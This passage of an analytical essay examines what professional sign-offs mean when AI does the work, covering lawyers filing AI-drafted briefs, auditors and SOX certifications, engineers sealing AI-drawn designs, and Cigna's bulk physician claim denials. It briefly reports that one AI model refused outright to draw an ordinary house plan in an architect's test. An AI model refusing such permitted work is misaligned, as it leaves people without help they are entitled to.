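Datoo compares the lawyer to a fuse, which absorbs a failure but does not direct the current. When staff, contractors and AI systems share the work, there may be no single lawyer in control of it, but the law still holds one named person responsible. This is the legal profession's version of a wider theory that blame falls on the nearest human. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on the European Commission's Futurium forum, makes a harsher form of the complaint and treats Sullivan & Cromwell's motion as proof that human review cannot work.

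One bad motion can't prove that a firm's reviewers usually miss false citations, since nobody knows how many they caught. Most of the sanctioned lawyers could have found the errors by looking up the cases, often in minutes, and several had chosen to use the AI themselves.

But the complaint is right that courts have punished individual lawyers and spared their firms. In 2025 an Alabama judge sanctioned three lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm, but spared the firm because it had an AI committee and policies that the lawyers had ignored, Gan reports. In *Leiske v. Kidd* in 2026, a Delaware court ordered a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee to pay $2,500 personally. It spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees (Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*).

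These rulings usefully encourage firms to write policies, but they also let a firm protect itself with a policy that its deadlines leave no time to follow. To prevent this, a court could ask how many hours the firm had allowed for checking, as Thomas Cox in effect asked about Jeffrey Stephan's affidavits.

The comparison with a fuse fits best when the signer comes in late and knows little about the filing. Another Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-generated authorities, but fined only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The judge's leniency seems fair, but the case also shows that a lawyer can sign a brief with almost no time to read it.

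### Careless signatures and willing ones

Hardly anything is known about lawyers who decline to file AI-drafted work. The database contains only actual filings, so it would not include a lawyer who read a draft, found it false and refused to sign. Her discussions with the client are also normally confidential. If she withdraws, the commentary on the model rules suggests that a judge should ordinarily accept a statement that "professional considerations" require it. The prosecutors who refused in the Adams case are known because their letters became public, but a private lawyer would rarely be free to publish such a letter.

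Nearly all the invented-citation cases began with carelessness. LoDuca did not know the cases were fake when he signed, and he would presumably have removed them if he had. Some lawyers' conduct became more deliberate after they learned of the error. In *Leiske*, opponents pointed out that quotations in a brief did not exist, and the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases. In *People v. Crabill* (2023), a Colorado lawyer discovered fake citations before a hearing, did not tell the court and later blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and served 90 days of it.

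Better software can prevent careless signatures, and may already be doing so. It won't stop a lawyer who knows a motion is meant only to exhaust the other side but signs it because the client is paying. An AI system can draft such a motion in minutes with flawless citations, which makes the tactic cheaper. The falling count of hallucinations would not include such motions.

A lawyer's refusal to sign also matters less when the client can file without a lawyer. Individuals may sign their own papers in federal court, and the 885 entries for self-represented people suggest that AI now drafts some of these papers. A company can generally appear there only through a licensed lawyer, so it still has to find one willing to sign.

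## What stands behind an audit opinion or an officer's certification when AI does the testing?

At an American listed company, the officers' certification and the auditor's opinion on the accounts depend on each other. The officers cannot file a complete annual report without the opinion, and the auditor cannot finish the audit until senior managers sign a letter confirming that they have handed over all the financial records and disclosed any fraud they know of.

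Companies and their auditors are both starting to use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a speech from the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, cites press reports that companies use generative AI to help draft their financial reports and to gather information for journal entries, the individual records that make up the accounts. Some planned to have AI produce the first draft of their financial statements as early as the following year.

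### What the officers certify

Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, each officer states that he or she has reviewed the report. Each also states that, to his or her knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. The officers take responsibility for internal controls, the procedures meant to keep the company's records accurate, and say that they have evaluated them. They must tell the auditor and the board's audit committee about any serious weakness in those controls, and about any fraud, however small, that involves managers or employees with a significant role in the controls.

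Section 906 adds a shorter statement in which the officer certifies that the report complies with the reporting requirements of securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs knowing that this is untrue faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful. Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own, and the SEC mostly enforces it through civil cases.

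### How an auditor refuses

The partner who leads an audit can delegate the work, but PCAOB standards require her to make sure that her staff know what to look for and report significant problems upwards, and that someone reviews their work and whether it supports their conclusions. Supervision must be closer where the accounts are riskier or the team member is less able, a rule written with junior accountants in mind. A second partner from outside the team must also approve the result before the firm releases its opinion.

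If the auditor objects, the company usually changes the figures and gets a clean opinion, without anyone outside knowing. If the company won't change them, the auditor can issue a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for a stated problem, or an adverse opinion, which rejects them as a whole. The SEC generally won't accept a listed company's accounts with either. Even a mildly qualified opinion therefore has much the same effect as a missing signature, which gives the audit partner leverage and makes such opinions extremely rare in published accounts. Larger companies also need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. An adverse opinion on those doesn't block the filing, and auditors give one to very roughly one in twenty of the companies whose controls they test.

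The auditor can also resign. The company can then hire a replacement, but disclosure rules make the change hard to hide. The company must disclose it within four business days, whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. It must report any recent disagreement serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its opinion, and say whether it consulted the incoming firm on a disputed accounting question before hiring it. The departing auditor writes a public letter saying whether it agrees with the company's disclosure.

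In October 2024 Ernst & Young (EY) resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, a maker of AI servers, before issuing an opinion on the company's accounts. EY said it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it, and that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". The shares fell by about a third on the day the resignation became public. Super Micro disagreed with EY's decision and hired BDO as its new auditor within a month. A special committee of the board reported no evidence of misconduct by managers or directors. In February 2025 BDO gave a clean opinion on the accounts and an adverse one on internal controls.

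An outsider can't tell whether EY was too cautious or whether the scrutiny that followed its resignation produced evidence that the firm had been unable to get. Few signers could have as much effect by refusing as EY did. Its refusal delayed the report for months and cost shareholders billions of dollars on paper before another firm signed.

Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must tell management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial. The auditor must report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company fails to deal with it properly, and that failure is serious enough to justify resigning or departing from the standard opinion. The company then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the SEC within another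 day, whether or not it resigns.

Auditors have seldom gone that far. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, counted 29 section 10A reports between 1996 and May 2003, or about four a year. More than 12,000 companies were filing accounts at the time, and the frauds at Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth all fell in the same period. Some companies no doubt corrected the problem once their auditor warned them, but those three frauds suggest that auditors often missed illegal acts or didn't pursue them.

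The PCAOB's standard on clients' illegal acts is older than the regulator. Some investor advocates supported an earlier plan to strengthen the standard, but audit firms criticised it, and the board set it aside after Donald Trump's election, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (2026). The board is now considering a new version of the plan, which would also align the standard with section 10A.

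An auditor's objection can also fail inside her own firm. In a June 2026 speech, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, recalled the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*). Many observers concluded that even when people at Andersen knew the right accounting answer, the firm did not reliably follow it. In early 2001, Andersen removed Carl Bass, an in-house specialist who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from work on Enron after the company complained about him. Logothetis also described the audit of Adelphia, a cable company. The audit firm had correctly marked the client as risky and assigned a special review partner, but government allegations suggest that this partner never had effective control over the outcome.

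### How good were signed audits to begin with?

In 2025 PCAOB inspectors examined parts of more than 880 audits at over 200 firms. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of a firm's inspection report, which lists audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, whether or not the accounts were right.

Among the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). It then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). Smaller firms did much worse, with 2025 rates of 34% at BDO, which had taken over Super Micro's audit, and 33% at Grant Thornton. Across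 all inspected firms, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB.

Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 18 of 64 EY audits in 2024 and in three of 64 a year later, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of such a drop happening by chance at one in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the deficiency rate would have been about 14% to 17%. Either the audits improved very quickly, or the inspectors changed their methods or became more lenient. According to the analysis, the PCAOB would have good reason to study any new technology or staffing that caused the improvement and tell other firms about it, but it has said nothing.

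These rates do not describe American audits as a whole, because the PCAOB does not choose its sample statistically. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are not meant to assess a firm comprehensively. Still, inspectors at the peak judged that the largest and best-funded firms had signed about one in four of the inspected audits without enough evidence. AI testing does not have to be very good to improve on that, at least at catching errors.

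### What AI does in an audit

An earlier PCAOB staff review found that audit firms used generative AI mostly for administrative and research tasks, such as drafting memos (CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*). By March 2026, PwC and Deloitte were adopting AI agents for work such as analysing financial statements, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026).

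George Botic, a PCAOB board member, told accounting students in *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests* that firms use AI to assess where the accounts are most likely to be wrong and, in some cases, to test every item. Auditors have traditionally tested samples. A team might read 60 of 40,000 sales contracts, while software can screen all of them. The partner still has to decide which risks matter, judge managers' estimates, and decide whether to believe their explanations. Logothetis says AI can do only part of an auditor's job, though he expects it to make accounting stronger (Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

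Botic worries about future auditors much as Bainbridge worried about plant operators. If AI takes over the basic procedures through which juniors learn judgment and scepticism, new auditors may start at what is now a senior or manager's level, reviewing work they have never done. He can imagine AI performing an entire audit, and asks whether the efficiency gain would be worth the risk to public trust.

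He also described a Senate hearing in 1933, when Congress was deciding who should check companies' accounts. Colonel Arthur Carter, who led a large accounting firm, argued for independent accountants. Senator Alben Barkley asked who would audit the auditors, and Carter replied, "our conscience". Congress made independent audits compulsory that year. In 2002, after deciding that conscience had not been enough, it created the PCAOB to oversee auditors.

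The auditor also has to understand the client's AI. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, issued a practice aid covering AI use by both auditors and their clients. It advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, either in the accounting itself or in other parts of the business that feed into it (Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

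### The British guidance

On 30 March 2026 Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published what it calls the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. The document, *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), divides the risks to an audit into three kinds:

- The tool's output may be deficient, for instance because the AI has invented or omitted something.
- The auditor may misuse a sound output. If a tool summarises the leases in a set of contracts, she may take this for a summary of everything in them and miss other obligations.
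- The firm's audit method may rely on the tool more heavily than auditing standards allow, even if the output is sound and everyone follows the method.

For AI agents, the guidance describes control points, where a person inspects interim results, authorises an action or chooses what happens next. A firm might place one after a certain amount of work, or before the agent takes a particular kind of action. The FRC recognises that the person may decide badly if she doesn't understand the task or trusts the machine too readily.

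A firm can use four kinds of safeguard. It can design the system well, test it before release (which the FRC calls certification), train staff and set rules for its use, and have people review or oversee what it does. More of one safeguard can make up for less of another. For example, the FRC accepts that less extensive review may be appropriate if a tool consistently tests well and staff know how to use it. The firm may also tolerate a higher risk of faulty output if the AI procedure would still leave the audit as a whole more reliable than the alternatives.

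Two worked examples differ greatly in how much the auditor must read. In the first, a tool summarises board minutes, but the auditor must still read them herself. In the second, a tool scores a company's sales contracts for the risk that it has booked revenue wrongly. The tool looks for words such as "refund" and "bonus", weighs less obvious terms, and selects every contract above a set score for the auditors to test. Nobody checks the scores contract by contract. The auditor considers whether the selection fits what she knows of the company, and the tool flags uncertain cases for human help.

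The second example is a sensible way to catch errors. Auditors never read most of the contracts, and a selection based on the content of all of them should be better than one based on size or guesswork. The tool is a weaker defence against a company that wants to deceive its auditor. A finance chief who knew which terms raised the score could keep them out of the contracts. The tool requests human help only when its confidence is low, so a misleading contract that it scored as safe with high confidence would normally reach a human only by chance.

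In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the statement that accompanied the guidance, the FRC says that accountability for audit quality "remains unchanged" and that the human auditor is always accountable. In Britain this includes the Responsible Individual, the person licensed to sign the audit report. Partners have always been accountable for contracts that nobody on the team read, but which contracts the team reads now depends on prompts and score thresholds set by a central team rather than by the partner's colleagues on the audit.

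Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology faculty board at ICAEW, an institute of chartered accountants, welcomed the three categories of risk but was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph, on Page 35" (ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026)). The guidance mentions it on several other pages, but only in passing. Clark has a point, since the FRC gives far more space to designing and testing tools than to keeping reviewers alert. The guidance also explicitly leaves out the risk that firms will lose human expertise over time, which is Botic's main concern. Clark's colleague Ian Pay added that smaller firms don't have the specialist teams that the guidance assumes they have.

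### The American regulator's position

The PCAOB has no comparable document. It has amended its standards to cover technology-assisted analysis, but those changes do not address AI specifically. According to CalCPA, firms therefore assume that the existing standards allow them to use AI if they validate it properly.

People at the PCAOB had different worries about AI in 2025. One speech, *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (PCAOB, 2025), argued that the regulator must not become the outlier that discourages useful technology while other regulators promote it. In December, the PCAOB's Botic said that AI could greatly reduce the risk of missing irregularities but might also threaten auditors' scepticism and judgment (NYSSCPA, *PCAOB's Botic flags opportunities and risks in AI*, 2025).

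The Trump administration installed new leadership at the PCAOB in February 2026, and the board asked the public what its priorities should be. In dozens of letters, respondents listed AI and private equity's growing role in accounting as the top risks, Bloomberg Law reported in *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). By November the PCAOB had not opened a separate standard-setting project on AI. Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists a research project on technology and plans for staff guidance on the use of what it calls "super intelligence" by companies and auditors. Staff guidance can help auditors apply the existing rules, but it does not change them.

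The change most likely to affect AI is in inspections. Logothetis wants them to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control, with reviews of individual audits serving partly to test how that system works. A new quality-control standard takes effect on 15 December 2026. Concentrating on the system suits AI, because a fault in one tool could affect thousands of audits, and inspectors would do better to examine the tool than to find the same fault in file after file. The approach is less useful for checking whether partners refuse to sign when they should. When a partner gives in to an important client, the failure may leave no trace in the firm's procedures, and somebody has to look closely at that audit to find it. Logothetis says reviews of individual audits will continue, but their number and selection will change.

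Who owns an audit firm can also affect what its sign-off is worth. By Botic's count, 12 of the 25 largest American accounting firms had taken private equity investment by January 2026, up from none in 2020. Accountants still own the part of the firm that signs audits, but Botic fears that investors who expect to sell within three to seven years will encourage cost-cutting. A partner in such a firm may find it harder to lose a large client over a matter of principle.

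### The signatures beneath the certification

A chief executive can't personally check every sale. Section 302 requires the certifying officers to design controls so that material information reaches them from "others within those entities", meaning the company and its subsidiaries. Many companies do this partly through sub-certification, in which lower-level managers sign statements about their own areas.

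Suppose a company that sells hospital scanners is about to miss its quarterly target. A salesman persuades a hospital to take twelve scanners early by promising, in a private email, that it can send back any it doesn't need. Because of that promise, the company may not be entitled to count the whole sale as revenue yet. Before the quarterly report goes out, people sign in this order:

| Signer | What the signer states | What a false statement could cost |
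|---|---|---|
| Salesman | He has disclosed every side agreement with a customer | Job and commission |
| Regional sales head | She has asked her team and knows of no undisclosed terms | Job and bonus |
| Divisional controller | The division has booked its revenue correctly | Job, and any accounting licence |
| Head of the division | The division's figures and controls are sound | Job, bonus and shares |
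| Finance chief and chief executive | The statements that sections 302 and 906 require | Prison, fines and a ban from serving as an officer |

The law requires only the signatures in the last row. Company rules require the others, though anyone in the chain who knowingly falsifies the books can also be prosecuted. If the salesman signs falsely, the company can dismiss him and investigators can press him to say who knew.

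Suppose AI agents take over the first three rows. One agent deals with the hospitals and reads the contracts, another confirms that it has found no side agreements, and a third books the revenue. Each can produce a statement with the same wording as before. This could greatly reduce honest mistakes, because an agent can search every contract and email in the division, while a salesman may forget what he promised in March.

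An AI agent faces no penalty for a false statement. It has no job, licence or liberty to lose, and the law against falsifying a company's books applies to people. But this also means a manager can't frighten it. A salesman may keep quiet about a side agreement to protect his commission, and a sales head may do the same to protect her bonus, while an agent told to report every side agreement has no such reason to hold back.

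The outcome therefore depends on who writes the agents' instructions. If the division head tells them to search signed contracts but not email, none will find the promise. Each will accurately report that it found nothing, and the finance chief will receive a clean set of statements. The auditor's tool might also miss the promise if it screens only contracts.

A chain of people is less predictable. Suppose five employees know about the promise and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. That estimate is generous because colleagues influence one another, and HealthSouth's accounting staff kept their fraud going for years. Still, five agents running the same model under the same instructions behave much more like one employee than like five. They will almost certainly report the promise if their instructions cover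 email, and never if the instructions exclude it. Using different models would help with accidental mistakes because, as the FRC notes, one may catch what another misses, but no model can find the promise in email it isn't allowed to search.

After a fraud, investigators would also have fewer witnesses. Prosecutors at Richard Scrushy's trial could call his former finance chiefs, who had pleaded guilty, but prosecutors cannot offer an AI agent a lighter sentence in return for testimony. The agent's records, if the company keeps them, might be better evidence than a frightened employee's memory, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Those records could be used to convict a chief executive who typed an instruction to ignore email, but they would support a claim of ignorance from one who only approved a system that others had set up and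 never asked what it searched.

Penalties that don't depend on what an executive knew remain more effective when AI does the testing. Since late 2023, stock-exchange rules have required listed companies that correct their accounts to recover excess bonuses from executives, whatever caused the error. Executives therefore have some money at stake in what the agents do, though the amount may be small compared with how much a fraud could raise the value of their shares.

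A company could also put a named person in charge of each agent, preferably someone outside the division whose sales the agent checks, and have that person sign in the agent's place. That person could honestly certify which records the agent searches and who can change its instructions, but could not rule out that a salesman had made the same promise by telephone.

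## What does an engineer's seal mean on a design drawn by AI?

An engineer who seals a design is stating that she controlled the work as the design developed. American licensing law calls this control "responsible charge". Checking a finished design is therefore generally not enough for her to seal it, whereas a lawyer can sign a brief she received finished, as long as she checks it.

Each state licenses its own engineers. The state boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which publishes a model for their legislation. The *Model Law* (2023) defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. Unlicensed employees may help with a design, but they may not make the final engineering decisions, and a licensed engineer must verify their work.

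States differ on which documents need a seal. Alabama's statute, as quoted by the law firm Baker Donelson, requires a seal on every drawing, plan, specification and report that an engineer issues. According to CSI (2024), an association for people who write construction specifications, most statutes require seals only on certain documents but require a licensed professional to be in responsible charge of all the design work. Sometimes the seal has an immediate legal effect. Under the model law, a county recorder may not file a land survey that lacks a surveyor's signature and seal.

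Plan stamping means sealing work that one neither prepared nor controlled. Under the model law, a board can fine an engineer for it or revoke her licence without showing that the design was unsafe. If plan stamping were allowed, an unlicensed designer could buy a seal for a small fee, and a permit office could not tell from the drawings.

The rule also makes it harder to replace an engineer who refuses to seal a finished design. Her employer cannot lawfully take the drawings to a colleague for a stamp, because the colleague had no control over them. He would have to take over the design and work through it himself, which could take weeks and might show him what had troubled her. An AI system that can redo the design in an afternoon, under the new engineer's instructions, removes most of that delay.

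### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981 two suspended walkways, one directly below the other, fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, and killed 114 people. In the original design, both hung from the same long steel rods, which ran from the ceiling through the beams of the upper walkway to the lower one. A nut on each rod held up the upper beam. The long threaded rods were awkward to make, so the steel fabricator proposed two sets of shorter rods, with the lower walkway hanging from the beams of the upper one.

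With the long rods, the nut under the upper beam carried only the upper walkway, because the lower walkway's weight went straight up the rod. With the shorter rods, the same nut carried both walkways, which doubled its load. Federal investigators found that even the original connection had only about 60% of the strength that the city's building code required. With the load doubled, the connection had only about 30% of the required strength.

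The change appeared on the shop drawings, the detailed drawings a fabricator works from, which went to the structural engineers for review. A technician there asked about it, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, told him the two arrangements were basically the same. Nobody calculated the load on the new connection. The engineers had expected the fabricator to design it, and the fabricator thought the engineers already had, much as Jeffrey Stephan and GMAC's lawyers each relied on the other to check the affidavits.

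Missouri revoked the licences of Duncan and of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings. They argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. In 1988 the state's court of appeals upheld the revocations, holding that Gillum's seal had made him responsible for the structure, including the parts he had left to others.

Both men lost their licences for failing to catch an error. The case shows that a seal gives little protection if nobody has done the calculation. It does not show whether a seal helps an engineer refuse, because nobody had asked them to approve something they knew to be dangerous. A technician asked the right question, and AI drafting may leave firms with fewer technicians.

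### Thirteen models draw a house

In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now* (October 2026), the architect Stephen Gallagher describes asking 13 AI models to produce a full set of construction drawings for a simple house. He gave each model his rough sketches of the house and a full set of drawings he had made for a different one. The models drew without using existing design software.

Claude Opus 3, from 2024, refused to draw anything. Models from 2025 and early 2026 mostly produced simple, cartoonish drawings, and none released before September 2026 drew the floor plans without significant layout errors. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, was the only model to get the roof right, and Gallagher judged its final set of drawings good enough to obtain a building permit.

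That is one architect's opinion of one simple house, and he did not help the models equally. The weakest got no feedback, while Opus 5.5, whose first draft was the best, got written comments and two rounds of marked-up drawings. He thinks this is realistic because senior architects correct their juniors' drafts in the same way, but it means the final sets don't rank the models fairly. He was also testing drafting, so his results are weak evidence on whether a model can work out the load on a connection. In many states, a simple house would not need an engineer's seal anyway.

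The speed of the change matters more than the ranking. Gallagher expects architects to move quickly from drawing to supervising, as software engineers did over the past year. His two rounds of corrections look much like responsible charge, since he shaped the design as it developed. But he made them because the drafts had mistakes. If a later model gets everything right the first time, the engineer will receive a complete design that she had almost no part in.

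### Can an engineer be in responsible charge of an AI system?

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) says in its position statement that an engineer who reviews drawings after their preparation, without involvement in the design, is not in responsible charge. Taken literally, this means an engineer who types a short request and receives a complete bridge design cannot seal it, however carefully she checks it.

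NSPE's ethics board was more flexible in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, one of five new cases that the society's *PE Matters* (2025) announced in September. The case concerns an environmental engineer whose mentor, who used to review his drafts, has retired. He uses AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant, and checks the important facts against journal articles. He also uses an unfamiliar AI tool to draw plans for changes to the groundwater system, but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local rules require.

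The board ruled that using AI to draw the plans was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer acted unethically by sealing them after so little review, because he had not kept responsible charge. It accepted his checking of the report, but faulted him for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It found that he had no general duty to tell the client he had used AI.

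NSPE compares directing an AI system to directing an intern. The engineer should set the guidelines and constraints, challenge the output, and accept a design only after understanding it. This test is workable but hard to reconcile with the position statement, since the engineer's approved work on the report was largely checking a finished draft. The board seems to have cared more about how thoroughly he engaged with the material than about when he did so.

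Unlike NSPE, state boards can take away an engineer's licence, and one of them has set a more demanding test. Under the AI guidelines that the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved in July 2025, an engineer must be able to reproduce an AI system's output without using AI. She should give the system only data she has verified, and keep records of inputs, outputs and how she validated them. She should not use AI to take on work outside her established competence.

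The guidelines require the engineer to be able to reproduce every result, though she need not actually do so, and she may use conventional software. That is reasonable for engineers who trained before AI, but it will be harder for those who trained with it. It could also rule out some good designs that an engineer can verify but could not have produced herself. New Mexico's statutory definition, reproduced by Counsel Stack, may be easier to meet. It also requires direction and control, but only to ensure that a licensed engineer has "critically examined and evaluated" the work, which she can do with an AI's design.

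National rules have barely changed. In 2025, NCEES adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI (NCEES 2025). But none of the 13 amendments its drafting committee proposed in *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (NCEES 2026) would change the definition of responsible charge.

Britain has no general licence for engineers, so professional bodies there mostly guide their own members. The Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE), whose members design heating, ventilation and similar systems, issued a statement on AI in November 2026. CIBSE summarises the statement as promoting innovation while reinforcing professional accountability, human judgement and building safety.

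The American industry takes much the same position. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 people, including heads of engineering firms, public clients, insurers and licensing officials. All of the groups said that engineers remain responsible for the work they deliver. The interviewees were not a representative sample, but most engineers would probably agree. It is harder to agree on how many hours an engineer should spend checking the work.

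Engineers are also under pressure to use AI. The law firm Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI revolution* (2025) warns that a designer who refuses to adopt widely accepted AI tools may face malpractice claims, though it adds that responsible charge means judgment and the ability to explain a design, not rubber-stamping. An engineer who objects to AI on principle may therefore be in a weak position, though her position is much stronger if she objects to a specific part of a design, such as a beam.

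### Three ways to check the design

An engineer can check a design by reading the drawings, recomputing the critical parts herself, or running the design through separate software. The Hyatt connection is a useful test of all three methods.

Reading drawings is quick and catches many problems. That is how the client in the NSPE case found the missing safety features and the technician in Kansas City noticed the extra rods. But a drawing of two rods does not show that the load on a nut has doubled. Duncan heard about the change and still thought it made no difference. Neat, professional drawings may make a reader less suspicious, much as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment trusted wrong suggestions after ten good ones.

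The engineer recomputes a part by working out her own answer from the loads, preferably before she sees the AI system's. For the walkways this would have taken a few lines of arithmetic. But she can do it for only a small part of a large building. Suppose a design has 400 connections and she recomputes 20, chosen at random. If the AI system has made the same mistake in 40 of the 400, she has a nearly 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one connection is wrong, the chance is 5%.

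Random checks suit some kinds of work. *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement*, from the British surveyors' body RICS, describes a standard in force since March 2026 that accepts random checks for high volumes of AI output but keeps the firm accountable for each item. A structural engineer, though, should choose her 20 connections deliberately, starting with those whose failure would bring something down. The Hyatt hangers would have been near the top of her list, since nothing else held the walkways up. To choose well, she must understand how the whole structure stands, and she is more likely to understand it if she helped design it.

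Separate software can test every beam in minutes and is probably the best of the three at catching ordinary errors across a large design. But somebody has to describe the building to the program, and if it imports the AI system's model with a wrong load in it, it won't catch the mistake. At the Hyatt, a program that analysed the beams and rods but not the connection between them would have missed the fault. The engineer also depends on whoever set the program up, and an employer who wants to save steel could choose lenient assumptions.

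Redoing the calculations herself is the best protection for an engineer who may have to refuse to seal a design. If the firm's software has passed a connection and she says only that it looks weak, she will probably lose the argument. But if her own calculations show twice the permitted load, her employer has to find a mistake in them or overrule her knowingly. She can also show them to the permit office or the licensing board, and neither has to trust her instincts or the firm's software. A sensible firm would still run the software over the whole design, and give her a day or two to work through the most important parts.

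### The permit office and the unsealed factory

The local building department also examines the drawings before it issues a permit, so it can stop a dangerous design even if an engineer gave in to the firm and sealed it. Few other signers' work gets this kind of outside check. A court clerk, for example, will reject an unsigned complaint but does not check whether its claims are true.

England is particularly strict about tall residential buildings. Since 2023, developers have needed a regulator's approval of the design, a stage called Gateway 2, before starting construction.

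American permit reviewers mostly check compliance with the building code. They seldom repeat an engineer's calculations and rely on the seal as evidence that somebody competent did them. They usually do not see shop drawings, which come later, so they could easily miss a change like the one in Kansas City. If AI lets firms submit many more designs, reviewers will have less time for each one and will rely on the seal even more.

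Much engineering work never goes to a permit office or needs a seal. Many states have an industrial exemption, which lets a manufacturer's own employees design its products without a licence. The exemption clause in NCEES's model law does not include this exemption, but because state legislatures have added it, most of the country's engineers have no licence they could lose and no seal they could withhold. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch worked in this exempt part of the profession. An AI company may need sealed drawings for the roof of its data centre, but not for the chips or robots it designs.

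Some states also exempted utilities from needing an engineer's seal. In September 2018 a gas company in Massachusetts replaced an old main using a work plan that overlooked the main's pressure-sensing lines. When workers disconnected the main, the pressure in it fell, and the pressure regulators responded by sending high-pressure gas into people's homes. The fires and explosions killed one person and damaged 131 buildings. No licensed engineer had sealed the plan, because state law did not require it. Federal investigators recommended ending the exemption, and by the end of the year Massachusetts began requiring a professional engineer's seal on such plans.

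## Do physicians decide the insurance denials that the law reserves for them?

Unlike an engineer's seal, which lets a project go ahead, the sign-off that many states require in health insurance is for refusals. An insurer may pay a claim without asking a doctor, but it may not refuse one on medical grounds unless a physician, or another clinician who understands the treatment, has decided that the patient did not need it. Such a refusal is called an adverse determination, and the process that leads to it is called utilization review. The review can happen before treatment, when a doctor asks the insurer to approve a procedure, or afterwards, when the bill arrives.

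States reserve these denials for physicians for two main reasons. A claims clerk cannot judge from a patient's symptoms and history whether she needed a scan. The insurer also saves money by refusing to pay, so lawmakers wanted the decision made by someone with a licence and professional duties of her own. Insurers employ doctors, usually called medical directors, to make these decisions. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine patient records, review the coverage policy and use their expertise.

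The rule covers only refusals for medical reasons. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, use software to reject wrongly coded claims, and no doctor needs to review them.

### How Cigna's system worked

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, were rejecting claims in bulk without opening patients' files. Their report drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

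Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, joined Cigna in 2010 to help it find savings. At the time, a nurse screened each doubtful claim and a medical director reviewed it. This could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for a cheap test than to review the claim. Muney's team listed tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which Cigna would accept each one. The system, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), marked a claim for denial if the diagnosis was not one accepted for that test or procedure. It sent these claims to a medical director, who signed off on the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 took 10 seconds.

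Cigna sent one of these denials to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency because of bone pain. The test confirmed the deficiency, but the denial letter, signed by a Cigna medical director, said the test was not medically necessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

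According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of physician time, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one doctor. At ten minutes each, the same denials would have required about 150 doctors working full time for the two months.

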